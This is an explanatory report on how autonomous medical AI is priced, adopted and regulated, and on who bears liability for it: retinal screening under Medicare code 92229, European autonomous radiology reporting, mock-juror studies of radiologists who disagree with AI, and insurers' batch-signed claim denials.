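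In the trial, 33 people (4% of those with a completed reading-centre grade) got no result because their images were poor, and ten of them had retinopathy. Hanhart and colleagues report that in practice 12% to 43% of images are ungradable when clinics don't widen patients' pupils.

Retinopathy is also rarer in ordinary screening than in the trial. If 100 of 1,000 patients have it and the software performs as it did in the trial, it catches 87, misses 13 and wrongly flags 84 others. About half of the positive results are then wrong, which an eye specialist will discover at the referral visit. About one in 64 of the negative results is wrong, and those patients aren't due for another eye exam for a year.

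### How Medicare priced a test with no doctor's work

The AMA created CPT code 92229 for this service in 2021. Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) quotes the code as covering retinal imaging "with point-of-care automated analysis with diagnostic report". This posed an unusual problem for CMS, because Medicare's payment formula starts from a doctor's work and the equipment and staff that support it.

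The most detailed account of what CMS did is *AI Assesses CMS Pricing History of 92229* (2026), an AI-written history that its publisher labels as unverified. It describes these steps:

- CMS gave the code zero work RVUs, since no doctor interprets the images.
- The AMA committee that advises on prices recommended counting a $25 fee for each software analysis as a direct cost. CMS refused, because it considered the fee a general business expense.
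- Without the fee, the formula would have counted little beyond a technician's time and a few cents for the camera. CMS therefore left the 2021 price to its regional contractors.
- For 2022 CMS set a national price by copying the value of code 92325, for modifying a contact lens. The two services have little in common clinically, but CMS judged their total costs similar. The result was about 1.36 RVUs, or $45.69.

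The contractors' prices in 2021 varied widely. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reported $55.00 from one contractor and $54.51 from two others, but only $29.45 in Ohio and $28.42 in Kentucky, which had one of the country's highest rates of diabetes.

At 1.36 RVUs and the 2026 conversion factor of $33.40, the price would be about $45. However, CMS recalculates practice expenses every year, and the question that prompted the AI-written history, posted in June 2026, puts the code at around one RVU, or $30 to $40. The current national rate is therefore probably between $30 and $45. Medicare's efficiency cut does not directly affect the rate, because the code has no work RVUs.

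### Why clinics seldom use the code

For a study in *JAMA Ophthalmology*, researchers searched the records of almost five million people with diabetes at 62 American health care organisations. Hutton (2024) reports in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* that only 3,440 of them had the AI test between 2021 and 2023, which the researchers calculated as 0.09%. Clinics used the test 58 times per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023, so the national price had no visible effect.

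These records miss many eye examinations. Only 4.2% of the patients had any eye-imaging code in five years, partly because eye specialists often examine a retina without billing for a photograph. The comparison with other remote imaging is more informative. Use of the older codes, under which a person reads photographs sent from elsewhere, rose 185% between 2021 and 2023. Clinics evidently wanted retinal photographs, and most chose human readers.

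The researchers point to cost, lack of awareness, the difficulty of fitting the test into a clinic's routine and the need for FDA approval of the software with particular cameras. Cost could matter even when the clinic is paid for the test, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the camera costs $14,000, the developer charges $25 per test and the technician's time costs $8 per test. If the clinic is paid $45 a test, it has $12 left over and needs about 1,170 tests to pay for the camera. With 250 patients tested a year, that takes almost five years. At Kentucky's 2021 price, the clinic would have lost more than $4 on every test before paying for the camera.

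The doctor's own pay is another possible obstacle. A primary care doctor whose bonus depends on work RVUs earns nothing for ordering the test but has to deal with the result. Referring the patient to an eye specialist costs the clinic nothing, even if the patient never goes.

The company's own figures also suggest modest use. McKeough reports in *Using entrepreneurship, and AI, to expand access to care* that the system is in hundreds of American clinics and has helped more than 50,000 people with diabetes. More than 30 million Americans have the disease.

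### The developer's promise to accept liability

When no doctor signs the reading, an injured patient has no obvious person to blame for it. Abràmoff proposed that the company take the doctor's place. In an interview by Robeznieks in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, he argues that a primary care doctor who uses the system is in effect outsourcing the eye examination and should not be liable for the system's performance. The company, Digital Diagnostics, states in its brochure that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". Hanhart and colleagues call this arrangement exceptional, because most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with doctors.

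The word "performance" limits the promise. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, summarises the principle that Abràmoff and others have set out. The creator should answer for harm if the clinic used the system properly and for its authorised purpose, and the clinic remains responsible for using it that way. Applied to LumineticsCore, that principle would divide some likely failures as follows:

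| Failure | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The software misses retinopathy in good images of an eligible patient | Developer |
| The clinic tests someone who already has a diagnosis of retinopathy | Clinic |
| The clinic receives a positive result and never refers the patient | Clinic |
| The patient has glaucoma, which the software does not look for | Not the developer, on this principle |

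The promise is also a contract between the company and the clinic. A patient who loses her sight can still sue the clinic or her doctor, and the contract determines how much of the bill the company pays. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its guide *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), advises health care providers to agree in advance who pays for the legal defence, who covers damages and in what circumstances. Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, point out in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023) that developers may cap what they owe a hospital or require the hospital to compensate them when its staff are at fault. The company's short public statements don't mention a cap.

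Insurance makes the promise more credible because a small company could not pay many large claims by itself. Fornadel and Moran (2020), two lawyers who defend device makers, report that IDx bought liability insurance to cover patient injuries. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* describes the cover as both malpractice and liability insurance.

No court appears to have ruled on the arrangement. Fornadel and Moran wrote in 2020 that courts had yet to deal with liability for medical AI, and Saenz and colleagues expected clarity only once judges had decided some cases. In Medical Economics' *When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?*, the head of a large malpractice insurer still says the law has no framework for suing a machine. We can infer little about the system's safety from the lack of cases, because relatively few people have had the test, retinopathy usually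 takes years to destroy sight, and disease the test misses may be found in the next year's photographs.

Moving liability from the doctor to the developer replaces an incentive to examine each image more carefully with an incentive to make the software more accurate for everyone. Suppose the software misses 13 cases per 1,000 patients and one miss in 1,000 leads to a payout of $200,000. Claims then cost the developer an average of $2.60 per patient. If 100,000 people took the test each year, halving the misses would save $130,000 a year. A low cap on liability, or a contract that makes the clinic liable for most failures, would remove much of that incentive.

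The AMA also holds that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability", according to its policy as quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*. That policy is not law, and payment under code 92229 does not depend on it, so a clinic can collect the same amount for a system whose developer accepts no liability.

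### Normal chest X-rays and mammograms in Europe

European regulators have gone further than the FDA and allowed autonomous reporting in radiology. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, launched ChestLink with a CE mark, the certification a device needs for sale in the European Union. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. Sectra's *Oxipit* describes ChestLink as the first product with a CE mark for autonomous chest X-ray analysis.

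ChestLink sorts adult chest X-rays by whether they need a radiologist. If it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, it writes and signs the report, and no radiologist reads the image. It sends the rest to a radiologist with suspected findings marked. Oxipit estimates that the software can handle 15% to 40% of a department's daily chest X-ray reports. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* says that one early customer was a clinic in Kaunas that takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year and uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers.

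Danish researchers tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients. They found that it could remove up to 28% of the normal ones from radiologists' work, and that it made no major mistakes (AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). But with a sample that small, the true rate of major mistakes could still be as high as about one in 500, or some 200 a year at a clinic the size of the one in Kaunas. A British study used 82,761 clinical reports, but it judged the software by its agreement with those reports (AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*). If ChestLink had spotted something the radiologist missed, that would have counted against it.

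It is less clear who is liable when ChestLink misses a tumour. Sectra's product description, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, advertises automatic sign-off but does not mention liability. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* explains that liability under EU law does not vary with the level of autonomy a device is certified for. Because the radiologist who would once have signed the report has not seen the X-ray, the patient would probably have to claim against the manufacturer for a defective product or against the hospital for relying on the software. Claims against the manufacturer should become easier from 9 December 2026, when a new EU directive that treats software as a product is due to apply.

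*Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that Vara received a European certificate in September for issuing reports on normal mammograms without a radiologist. Radiologists used Vara's software in the German PRAIM study. The certificate allows Vara to sell the product in 32 countries, but each country's screening programme still decides how many people must read a mammogram.

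The FDA does not appear to have authorised any comparable system in radiology. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* stated in 2022 that no diagnostic radiology software was cleared for autonomous use, so responsibility stayed with the radiologist. By March 2026, according to Blake, the FDA had authorised 1,524 AI devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. But the newest chest X-ray products, such as those from DeepHealth and Harrison.ai, still leave the final report to a radiologist.

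In eye screening, by contrast, the FDA authorised a second autonomous system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a third system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

### No signature or an empty one

A signature from someone who has not examined the image misleads the patient, who reasonably assumes that a doctor checked the result. It also misdirects blame toward the signer. Hanhart and colleagues call professionals "liability sinks" when they answer for AI decisions they can barely control. Removing the signature makes it clear that the software made the decision. The hospital then has to ask whether the software is good enough to work without help, a question everyone can avoid when someone signs without examining the image.

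The AMA disagrees, at least in part. In June 2026 it adopted policies based on the principle that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously, according to Physicians Practice (2026). Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that there must always be "meaningful physician oversight". That position is hard to reconcile with the AMA's own billing class for autonomous services. But the objection is serious, because even a hurried doctor sometimes notices a mistake that would be missed if nobody read the image.

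The loss from removing a doctor's review depends on what the doctor would have caught. In primary care retinal screening, that is close to nothing, because the doctor on site can't read the image. A specialist could, but Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If 100 of 1,000 patients have retinopathy and half of the 1,000 see a specialist, even a perfect specialist finds only about 50 cases. The software would flag 87 of the 100 if everyone took the test at a routine visit. For the software to improve on the specialist's total, more than 50 of those 87 patients, or about 57%, would have to go to their referral appointments, which is far from certain among people who have been skipping eye examinations. The case for autonomy is strong here, but only if the clinic follows up its referrals.

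The objection is stronger for mammograms, because radiologists in the PRAIM study found some cancers on mammograms that Vara's software had tagged as normal. At the study's rate, a programme that screened 100,000 women and left the tagged mammograms unread would miss roughly seven of the more than 600 cancers that radiologists now find. It would also save radiologists several hundred hours of reading. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how they use that time. If the programme simply employed fewer radiologists, the only benefit would be the money saved.

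### What replaces the signature

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* identifies a less obvious drawback of autonomous screening, which is that the hospital loses continual feedback. Each correction a radiologist makes to a report reveals an error, so without that review the hospital has to look for errors deliberately.

Before ChestLink goes live, Oxipit runs it on a customer's old X-rays, sometimes several years' worth, and compares its results with the radiologists' reports. Sectra recommends the autonomous version for departments that already use a semi-autonomous one. Saenz and colleagues describe hospital committees that run new AI silently alongside normal care and continue to monitor its performance after launch.

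ChestLink gives its users a page with live updates and daily summaries of the cases it has reported (AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*). Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, compares the software's outputs with preset accuracy thresholds, according to Blake. Such systems can quickly show that the software has started labeling far more images normal, perhaps because of a new camera or scanner, but they can't show that a particular normal result was wrong unless someone supplies the right answer.

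In retinal screening, a clinic network could estimate how many cases the software misses by sending a random sample of negative results to a specialist. If the software performed as it did in the trial and 10% of patients had retinopathy, 500 re-read negatives would contain about eight missed cases. If the software began to miss twice as many, there would be about 15, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. This method is impractical in breast screening because specialists would have to re-read about 77,000 mammograms tagged as normal to find ten cancers. Programmes have to rely on cancer registries instead.

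Hospitals can also run an archive of images with known answers through the software at any time. This works better than planting cases for a human reader, because testing doesn't change how the software performs. But old images won't reveal a problem with a new camera or an operator who takes blurred photographs. Someone has to check recent images too, and the costs that CMS considered in pricing code 92229 were for the technician, the camera and the software, not for a specialist to re-read a sample.

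## Malpractice: how mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Most AI results in American medicine still need a doctor's signature, and malpractice law is supposed to give that doctor a reason to check them. The strength of that reason depends on how juries treat a doctor who overruled software that was right or relied on software that was wrong. Juries have decided hardly any such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones.

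### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one such experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 adults living in the US who spoke English as a primary language, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. About half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The others read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. Each participant read one of five randomly chosen versions and then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient or the patient's family.

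AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, and is wrong about 50% of the scans it flags | 48.8% | 73.1% |

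The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had caught the abnormality than when there was no AI. The difference was about 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

The radiologist gained little when the AI had also missed the abnormality. The differences from the version without AI were six and two points, which could easily be due to chance. A radiologist therefore can't count on much more sympathy from jurors when the AI made the same mistake.

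Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Hindsight could also explain the penalty. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, wrote that it is hard to convince lay jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality they can see once someone has pointed it out. AI marks the abnormality before the harm happens, and according to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep such marks on the stored images permanently.

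Mock jurors may also have had sound reasons for part of the penalty. A bleed that software can find is probably easier to see than one it misses, and ignoring a warning is some evidence of carelessness. The experiment can't show how much of the penalty came from this reasoning and how much from exaggerated faith in AI.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

In the brain-bleed case, 48.8% of participants who knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms sided with the patient against the radiologist who had overruled it, compared with 72.9% of those who didn't know. This leniency makes sense up to a point, since a radiologist using such software has to reject half of its flags to do the job properly. But each flag also carries an even chance of a brain bleed, so the radiologist has a very good reason to look carefully before ruling one out.

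The other error rate helped the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that hearing that the AI is imperfect makes people more tolerant of mistakes in general. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such accurate software must have been hard to see. Both error rates had smaller effects in the cancer case, and with roughly 136 people in each group, neither effect is clearly distinguishable from chance.

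Both error rates depend on how common the disease is, as well as on the software. Suppose a program flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 10% of scans without one.

| Of 1,000 scans | 50 have a bleed | 200 have a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Scans flagged | 140 | 260 |
| Flags that are false alarms | 95 (68%) | 80 (31%) |
| Scans cleared | 860 | 740 |
| Cleared scans that have a bleed | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.7%) |

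A lawyer defending a radiologist who overruled the AI would prefer the 68%, and the patient's lawyer would prefer the 31%. A high rate of false alarms can also be deliberate. A training example in Mello, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, describes software that alerts a nurse when it predicts at least a 25% risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If its predictions are accurate, three of every four alerts at that threshold will be false alarms, which a jury could easily mistake for a sign of bad software.

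Publishing a very low error rate for cleared scans could weaken the signer's reason to check them. In the brain-bleed case, when participants knew the error rate of an AI that had also missed the bleed, 34% sided against the radiologist, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. If the signer's expected cost from an uncaught error (L in the first section's model) fell in the same proportion, it would drop from $1,000 to about $600. Carefully checking an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases would then save the signer about $6 but still cost $10.

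### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

The same research group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the CT scan, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

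In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again with it. Of the 142 participants given the first version, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) given the second. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 11 to 33.

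AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the 53% is close to the earlier result for a radiologist working without AI. The independent first reading therefore seems to have removed the AI penalty, although the two results come from separate groups of participants.

According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may see two readings as a deliberate process and one reading as passive deference to the machine. Deference is an odd explanation, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Participants may have thought that two looks were more careful than one, or that a bleed the radiologist missed twice must have been faint. The experiment had no version in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result both times, so it can't show whether participants valued having the first reading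 done without the AI or just having a second reading.

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk. As an invented example, suppose a radiologist overrules a correct AI flag once in 5,000 scans, a tenth of those mistakes lead to a trial, and losing costs $500,000. Cutting the chance of losing by 22 percentage points then saves $2.20 per scan (1/5,000 × 1/10 × 0.22 × $500,000). If the independent first reading adds one minute and the radiologist's time is worth $5 a minute, it costs more than it saves. The $2.20 mostly benefits the malpractice insurer, while the radiologist or the practice loses the minute.

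### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment, tested treatment instead of diagnosis. It described a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding participants who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

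In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 German laypeople in 2023, and with 248 German doctors in 2023 and 2024. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table lists both studies' average ratings by the dose the patient received.

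| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Americans, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first study, agreement with the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 whatever the AI recommended. Americans in 2020 therefore cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than whether the doctor had followed normal practice. In the replication, agreement added only 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. The pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect of agreement shrank by about two-thirds. The two studies differed in how they recruited people and slightly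 in how they worded the question, so changing attitudes to AI may not explain the drop.

German doctors gave higher ratings overall. When the AI had recommended the unusual dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one. The doctors came from four academic hospitals and may not resemble court-appointed experts.

All of these versions included the AI, so we can't tell from the ratings whether agreeing with it protects a doctor from liability or disagreeing with it increases the risk. Bernstein's experiment did include a version without AI, and most of the effect there came from disagreement. Jurors may also see choosing a dose as a matter of judgement, where expert advice is a good reason for a decision, but expect a radiologist to see what is on the scan.

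### From a mock verdict to a real claim

Participants in all these experiments read a short summary and decided alone. Real jurors see the scan, hear expert witnesses for both sides and argue with each other. A defence expert could testify that many competent radiologists would have missed the same bleed, while the patient's expert could testify that the bleed was obvious.

Deliberation could increase the AI penalty. If 12 jurors each decided independently at the rates in Bernstein's brain-bleed case, a majority would side with the patient 92% of the time when the AI had caught the bleed and 56% when there was no AI. If the majority then usually persuaded the others, the 17-point gap in individual jurors' decisions would become a gap of about 36 points in jury verdicts.

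The absolute percentages are a poor guide to real trials. Patients win only about a quarter of American malpractice trials, but more than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even in the version without AI. The differences between versions are more informative, because the stories were otherwise identical.

Most claims settle out of court and out of the public record, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. Tobia and colleagues argue that the likely verdict still influences the settlement. If a patient's injuries are worth $1 million, raising the patient's chance of winning from 56.3% to 72.9% makes the claim worth about $166,000 more. But the lawyers have to believe those percentages, and so far they have only a few experiments and hardly any verdicts to go on.

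### The incentive to accept a flag

A doctor who overrules a correct AI result may be sued, with the AI's mark as evidence. Malpractice law has no way to reward a doctor for overruling a wrong result, because doing so prevents the injury that a patient would sue over.

For a radiologist who thinks a flag is probably a false alarm, the safest response is often to recommend another test. Doing so has almost no downside for the radiologist, and if the test is another head CT, the radiologist or a colleague collects $39.41 for reading it. The patient bears the anxiety and radiation, and may also get a bill. Baird and Bernstein both warn about this kind of defensive medicine. Recommending more tests for every flag is not genuine review, because the radiologist hasn't judged whether the evidence supports the flag.

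Radiologists have a better incentive when the AI calls a scan normal. Participants mostly didn't excuse a radiologist for missing what the AI had also missed, so the threat of a lawsuit still gives radiologists a reason to look for the AI's misses. That reason is weaker when the AI misses less, and a good AI seldom misses anything.

Mock jurors also favored radiologists who read the scan independently before reading it again with the AI's result. The first reading can be genuine review, but the participants assumed that the radiologist had really interpreted the scan both times. If a log showed that the first reading had lasted three seconds, the patient's lawyer could present that to the jury. A hospital that adopts first readings for legal protection therefore has a reason to measure how long they take.

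### How courts treat reliance on software

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the decisions were outside medicine, and few concerned AI in health care. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello calls the signals from the courts "pretty faint". Radiology still had few precedents in November 2026, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

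Lawsuits over earlier imaging technologies also took years to appear. Berlin found that the first suits in Cook County, Illinois, came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

The most relevant decision is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023. A young man with a family history of congenital heart defects had a heart screening. The screening software wrongly classified him as "normal", his doctors followed that result, and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the argument that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right conclusion independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left final medical decisions to the doctors and partly because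 the developer was not a health care provider under state law.

Allowing a claim to go to trial means that relying on the software was not a complete defence, but it is not a finding that the doctors were careless. The mock jurors were similarly reluctant to excuse a radiologist just because the AI had also missed the bleed.

The patient still has to show that following the software, or departing from it, was unreasonable. Mello and Guha point out that AI often works better for some groups of patients than others, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted a particular result. They also suggest that courts could eventually fault a doctor or hospital for not using a tool that prevents injuries. If most radiologists come to use AI, the standard of care may include using it.

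Claims against developers face more obstacles. Some courts doubt that software is a product. Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. The patient also has to identify the flaw that caused the software's error, which is very difficult when even the developer may not understand how the model works. Federal law also blocks state claims over certain devices, mainly those that went through the FDA's most demanding review, but most imaging AI has not gone through that review.

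Some claims have survived these obstacles. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a drug-ordering program's confusing screens had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The patient's side could point to a specific flaw that a jury could see and understand, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside an image-reading model.

### Vendors' contracts and malpractice insurance

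Vendors usually write their contracts so that responsibility stays with the doctor. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026), an opinion piece by a psychiatrist, quotes typical terms such as "Not a substitute for professional clinical judgment" and "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions". Silvertooth has served on Texas Medical Board panels that assess whether doctors met the standard of care, and reports that nobody there accepts a software disclaimer as an excuse. Silvertooth argues that whoever signs off takes on a reviewer's liability without the time, records and authority that real review needs.

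Such terms have a legal purpose. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* advises that describing AI in marketing and training as an adjunct to independent medical decisions could reduce the risk of litigation. *Sampson* shows that the licence can help defeat a patient's claim against the developer even though the patient never signed it.

Contract terms can also conflict with the reason for buying the product. Suppose a vendor advertises that its software saves a radiologist one minute per scan, but its contract makes the radiologist responsible for checking every result. If a proper check takes a minute, it uses up all the time saved.

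Hospitals are better able to negotiate than individual doctors. Mello and Guha describe a buyer's market, with many developers competing for contracts and patient data. They recommend that developers agree to pay for errors in the software's output, and hospitals for errors caused by misuse or poor installation. A few developers of autonomous systems already accept liability for their software's performance, but those systems work without a doctor who signs off on the result and could be blamed for it.

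Little public information exists on whether malpractice insurers exclude AI errors or charge more for AI use. Their visible activity is mostly education. For example, a provider of nurses' malpractice insurance hosts Mello's training slides, and the Texas insurer mentioned in the first section publishes guidance on disclosure.

Premiums depend mainly on a doctor's specialty, location and history of claims. A radiologist who examines every scan therefore pays about the same as a colleague who signs AI results without reading them, until one of them is sued. Insurance pays most settlements, so the main consequences for the doctor are lost time, stress, a damaged reputation and an entry in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments that hospitals check before granting privileges. Insurers have the most to gain from fewer lost cases, so they could offer a discount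 to practices that record independent first readings.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless.

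The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. Developers can't use contracts to limit what they owe the patient. If a doctor's mistake contributed to the injury, the developer still owes the patient the full amount, although it may be able to recover a share from the doctor or hospital.

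A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, but this standard is less clear when everyone knows the product is imperfect. Suppose a developer discloses in the instructions that its program misses 5% of brain bleeds, and the program misses one. The developer will argue that the program worked as described, and the patient will argue that people are entitled to expect better.

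The directive doesn't help a patient whose radiologist overruled a correct AI, because the software worked. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review focused on Romania, explains that claims against the radiologist still require harm, a causal link and fault. The European Commission proposed a law to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive also leaves software already on the market under the old rules, at least until the developer substantially modifies it.

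### Shields for doctors and shared liability

American doctors want to move liability in the same direction. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AMA proposed a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and targets contract terms requiring customers to cover a vendor's losses. In November it called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It wants organisations that require the use of a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

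Hospitals generally agree that developers should monitor their systems' performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Radiologists are divided over who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

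The case for a shield is strongest when the doctor could not have caught the error. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor has no way to check. In the first section's model, this means that c, the chance that a careful look catches the error, is close to zero. Threatening the doctor with a lawsuit produces no extra safety, while threatening the developer might. By contrast, a radiologist who looks carefully at a CT scan has a good chance of seeing a bleed. If a shield cut the signer's expected cost from an uncaught error from $1,000 to $500, a careful look at the output of an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases would save the signer $5 per case instead of $10.

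Requiring doctors to use the product "as intended" could preserve some of that incentive. Most imaging AI is meant to assist a radiologist who reads the whole scan, so a radiologist who signs without looking isn't using it as intended. But a court would need evidence of how the radiologist read the scan. If it accepted the signature as proof, the shield would also protect radiologists who didn't look.

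A stricter version would protect only doctors who record an independent first reading and catch a minimum share of planted cases. That would reward review that a hospital can measure. But small practices would struggle to run enough planted cases, and a patient could lose a claim against a radiologist who is usually careful but was careless with that patient's scan.

The AMA's shield would also leave the AI penalty in place. It covers injuries caused by AI products, but a radiologist who overrules a correct AI causes the injury, so the shield wouldn't apply. In Bernstein's brain-bleed case, 50% of participants sided against a radiologist who missed the same bleed as the AI, and 73% sided against one who overruled an AI that had caught it. If the shield fully protected the first radiologist and did nothing for the second, that gap would widen from 23 points to 73, making it even safer to agree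 with the AI.

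## Insurance denials signed by company doctors

Health insurers also employ doctors to sign off on what software produces, and the result is often a refusal to pay. These doctors never meet the patients, who can seldom sue them for malpractice. The best-documented case is PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, adopted more than a decade ago. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, described it in a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

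### How PxDx handled a claim

PxDx checks bills after treatment:

1. The patient's doctor bills Cigna with one code for the service and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software looks up whether Cigna accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that service. If it does, Cigna pays automatically.
3. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
4. The medical director denies the claim as not medically necessary, signing electronically for a whole batch without opening any patient's file.

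The dispute is about the last step, when a company doctor signs the denials. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by a medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in one month. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

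### What an average of 1.2 seconds can prove

ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. ProPublica took the average from Cigna's documents and did not publish the individual times, so outsiders can't tell exactly when the timing of each denial began and ended.

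Denial counts can show how short reviews were even without timing records. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she had an average of at most 9.5 seconds per claim, which is too short to open a patient's file, read it and compare it with a coverage policy.

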